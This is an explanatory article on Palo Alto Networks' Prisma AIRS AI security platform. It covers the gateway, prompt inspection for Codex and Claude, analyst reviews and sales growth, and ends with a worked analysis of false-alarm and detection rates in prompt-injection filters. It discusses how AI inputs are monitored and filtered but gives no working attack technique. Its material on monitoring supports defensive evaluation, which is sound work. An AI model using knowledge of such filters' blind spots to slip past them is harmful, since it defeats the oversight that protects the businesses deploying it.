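If a company's programmers use coding assistants from several suppliers, each assistant may hold a key that gives it direct access to a paid model. The gateway lets the company keep those keys itself and issue limited credentials to each user and team. The company can then restrict which models they use, set a budget, and stop an assistant stuck in a loop of paid requests. The gateway also uses the existing runtime product to inspect prompts and responses.

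The gateway gives agents temporary identities and lets only authenticated agents make approved calls, according to Palo Alto Networks' *Announcing the General Availability of Prisma AIRS AI Gateway* (2026). This addressed identity impersonation, one of the three threats to agents that the company named at the April 2025 launch. Cost control and the choice among model suppliers were additions to the original five components.

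If all AI traffic goes through one gateway, a failure there could also interrupt every application behind it. The company advertised 99.999 percent availability, which would allow about five minutes of downtime a year. It also advertised routing delays of less than a millisecond per request, but gave no separate figure for inspection.

In August 2026 customers gained another way to send prompts for inspection, without a gateway or any change to their applications. OpenAI's Codex, a coding assistant, and Anthropic's Claude could submit business users' prompts to Prisma AIRS, which could block them before they reached the model. For Claude, the feature was available only in the US region and inspected only text.

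## How analysts and customers responded

Analysts welcomed Prisma AIRS when Palo Alto Networks announced it, and sales grew quickly from late 2025. But the early reviews were based mostly on the company's own description of the product, and sales figures don't measure how many attacks it stops or how often it blocks harmless requests.

### The early reviews

The technology analyst firm NAND Research called Prisma AIRS "a strong offering" in its *Research Note* on the launch and praised the platform's breadth. It liked that one platform both checked AI systems before use and protected them afterward. It also considered the attention to agents and the built-in red teaming advantages over suppliers of single-purpose tools.

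NAND Research's note closely follows the feature list in the company's press release. It presents the product's five components in the same order, as well as the six threats under runtime security, from prompt injection to hallucination. The public text includes no test results or customer quotes. The note treats red teaming as a strength of the product, although the module wasn't generally available until October 2025.

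A comparison with competitors would be more useful to a buyer, but NAND Research provides that only to its clients. It also discloses that it works, or has worked, with many technology companies, possibly including those in the note. Readers can't tell from this whether it did business with Palo Alto Networks, and the disclosure isn't evidence that Palo Alto Networks paid for the review.

The day after the launch, Network World's *Palo Alto unpacks security platform to protect AI resources* (2025) quoted a research brief by Jonathan Ho, an equity analyst at the investment bank William Blair, about the purchase of Protect AI. Ho expected Protect AI's technology and expertise to strengthen Palo Alto Networks' AI security products and speed up their development. The October releases of model scanning and red teaming fit that forecast. Ho's comments concerned the company's prospects, not how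 well the product detects attacks.

The same article, a product announcement, quotes John Grady of Enterprise Strategy Group, another analyst firm, praising the company's secure browser. The only customer quoted is Chase Hymel, Louisiana's chief information security officer, who was discussing Cortex XSIAM, the company's software for security operations teams. He said the state had cut its response time from over 24 hours to under two minutes. The article includes no customer statement about Prisma AIRS.

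### Growth in sales

The sales figures come from Palo Alto Networks, either directly or through journalists who covered its results. In August 2025 the company told investors that it had a "strong combined pipeline" for AI security, according to AlphaStreet. That pipeline, meaning deals it still hoped to close, also included its product for controlling employees' use of outside AI tools.

That November, in Palo Alto Networks' *Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), Arora said that the number of Prisma AIRS deals had more than doubled from the previous quarter. He gave no number in his remarks on the product, and deals can double easily when there are few to begin with. The first customer count came in February 2026, when Eberly reported in *Palo Alto Networks Advances Unified Security Platform in Fiscal Q2* that the product had more than 100 customers, over three times as many as a quarter earlier.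 It therefore probably had only about 30 at the end of October 2025, six months after the launch.

Growth was much faster after that. The table gives the company's totals, with annual recurring revenue (ARR), the yearly value of current subscription contracts.

| End of quarter | Customers | ARR |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | More than 100 | – |
| April 2026 | More than 300 | Less than $100 million |
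| July 2026 | More than 800 | More than $100 million |
| October 2026 | More than 1,000 | Nearly $170 million |

The April figures come from Palo Alto Networks' *Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026), in which Arora said the product would reach $100 million within a couple of quarters. The July figures come from the company's *Q4 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The October figures come from *5 Takeaways On Palo Alto Networks’ $4.5B Acquisition Deal, AI Growth* (Alspach, 2026), which reported what Arora told analysts on November 18.

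Prisma AIRS still contributed less than 2 percent of the ARR from the company's newer security products, which totaled $9.73 billion that month, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Palo Alto Networks Q1 2027* (2026). Around the time of the launch, Futurum Group's *Palo Alto Networks Q3 2025 Results Indicate Sustained Platform and AI Momentum* mentioned $400 million in "AI-related" ARR, but that total included products that use AI to detect ordinary attacks, and Prisma AIRS can have supplied only a small share of it.

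The October figures work out to an average of up to $170,000 a year per customer, though a few large contracts raise the average. In June 2026 Arora described a deal worth more than $20 million with a global consulting firm, the largest for Prisma AIRS up to then. In September he said a payments company had committed a "high-seven-figures" sum. Both are contract values, which may cover several years, while ARR counts only one year.

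The number of Prisma AIRS customers rose by about 500 between April and July 2026, more than in the whole previous year. Some of that increase may not have come from new sales. Palo Alto Networks completed its purchase of Portkey in the same quarter and may have added Portkey's existing customers to the total.

### When the four quarters began

Arora said in September 2026 that Prisma AIRS had passed $100 million in ARR "within four quarters of general availability", faster than any of the company's earlier products. He was describing the quarter that ended on July 31, 2026, which would put general availability at the beginning of August 2025. The November figure gives the same date, because Arora placed it five quarters after the launch.

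None of the five components was first released in August 2025, and other company statements suggest an earlier start. In the August 2025 remarks in AlphaStreet, the company said it introduced Prisma AIRS "in early Q4", or about May. Customers must also have signed some deals between May and July, because the number doubled in the following quarter. The company probably treats May to July 2025 as the launch quarter and starts counting with the next one.

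The claim of record growth depends on the starting date. July 2026 is five quarters after the April 2025 announcement of Prisma AIRS, but eight quarters after the first sales of AI Runtime Security, the older product that became its runtime component. Arora ignored that older product when he told investors in June 2026 that Prisma AIRS "was not in the market one year ago". If contracts for AI Runtime Security, first sold in summer 2024, count toward the $100 million, eight quarters is the fairer figure.

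### What a purchase can show

The consulting firm's deal is the best evidence of customer confidence the company has offered. The firm worked with Palo Alto Networks for several months before signing, and its AI applications and agents were running more than 2 trillion tokens a month on the platform. A business would be unlikely to send that much traffic through a filter that constantly broke its software. But Arora did not name the firm, so other buyers can't ask what it tested or found.

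The payments company, also an existing customer, already used many of Palo Alto Networks' products and bought Prisma AIRS as part of a $53 million deal that included network security. Buyers like these may have compared several prompt filters and chosen the best, or they may have preferred a supplier they already knew or a single contract. The sales figures would be the same in either case.

Renewals would be more informative, because by then a customer has used the product. Arora said net revenue retention was above 120 percent among customers that have standardized on the company's platforms, meaning the group was paying over 20 percent more than a year earlier, even after cancellations. The figure covers everything those customers buy from the company, so it doesn't show how many kept Prisma AIRS.

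Even a satisfied customer may not know how well a filter works, because the log shows only the attacks it blocks. An empty log can mean that nobody attacked or that the filter missed every attack. The security team may learn of a missed attack weeks later from some other sign, or may never learn of it.

Arora himself described a limit of filtering from outside. Explaining in November 2026 why the company planned to pay $4.5 billion for Applied Compute, which helps businesses train their own models, he said he could not intercept and understand another company's application. Alspach quotes him as saying, "I don't know how it's supposed to behave because I didn't train it." Arora proposed training a second model alongside each application to supervise it, and called this the future of AI security. He was arguing for an expensive purchase, so he had a reason to stress the weakness of existing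 methods. But the weakness is real, because a filter without information about an application's purpose can't reliably distinguish normal requests from abnormal ones.

### One percent of a million

A buyer needs to know what share of attacks the filter catches, what share of harmless requests it blocks, and how much delay each check adds. The buyer needs both shares because a filter can catch every attack by blocking every request, or avoid all false alarms by blocking none.

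Arora made a similar point in June 2026, though he was talking about AI models that look for security flaws, not Prisma AIRS. He said that their false positives often reach 25 percent and that a single mistaken block could take down a global network. The Prisma AIRS datasheet gives no detection rate for prompt injection.

A hypothetical example shows why the false-alarm rate matters so much. Suppose a bank's chatbot receives a million requests a month, 1,000 of them attacks, and the bank's filter catches 95 percent of attacks but wrongly blocks 1 percent of harmless requests.

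- Of the 1,000 attacks, the filter blocks 950 and misses 50.
- Of the 999,000 harmless requests, it blocks 9,990.

The filter therefore blocks 10,940 requests, and about 91 percent of them are harmless. Harmless requests outnumber attacks by almost a thousand to one, so the filter blocks many of them even though both of its error rates sound low. If an employee spends two minutes on each blocked request, the reviews take about 365 hours a month, the work of more than two people. Meanwhile, thousands of customers can't get an answer about their own accounts.

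When attacks are rarer, a smaller share of the alarms are real. With 100 attacks in the million requests, the same filter would catch 95 of them and block 9,999 harmless requests, so fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1 percent helps far more than catching the last few attacks. In the original example, it would leave 999 false alarms and 950 real ones, so about half the alarms would be real.

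If the filter raised alerts without blocking anything, customers would not be affected, but employees would probably start to skip alerts because there would be more than 10,000 a month.

Agents make the problem harder because one task can require many checks. Suppose an agent handles a loan application in 20 steps and the filter checks each step once, again with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. If the errors are independent, a harmless application would pass all 20 checks about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20), so the filter would interrupt nearly one in five. At a rate of 0.1 percent, it would interrupt about one in fifty. Delays also add up, so a check that takes a fifth of a second would add four seconds to the task.

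If the consulting firm's requests averaged 2,000 tokens, also an invented figure, its 2 trillion tokens a month would amount to a billion requests. A 1 percent false-alarm rate would then mean 10 million wrongly blocked requests a month. The firm would surely have noticed that, so either the real rate is much lower or the firm doesn't block on every alarm.

A buyer can estimate these rates before signing a contract. The bank could take 10,000 past requests that its staff have confirmed as harmless, run them through the scanning service, and count the alarms. At a true rate of 1 percent, it should see about 100 alarms, usually between 80 and 120, which is precise enough to tell a 1 percent filter from a 0.1 percent filter. The requests should come from the bank's own customers, because messages about loans and card numbers may set off alarms that messages to a shoe shop would not.

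Measuring the detection rate is harder. Past traffic may contain few known attacks, so the bank has to write some or hire people to write them. With 200 test attacks, a filter that truly catches 95 percent would usually score between 92 and 98 percent.
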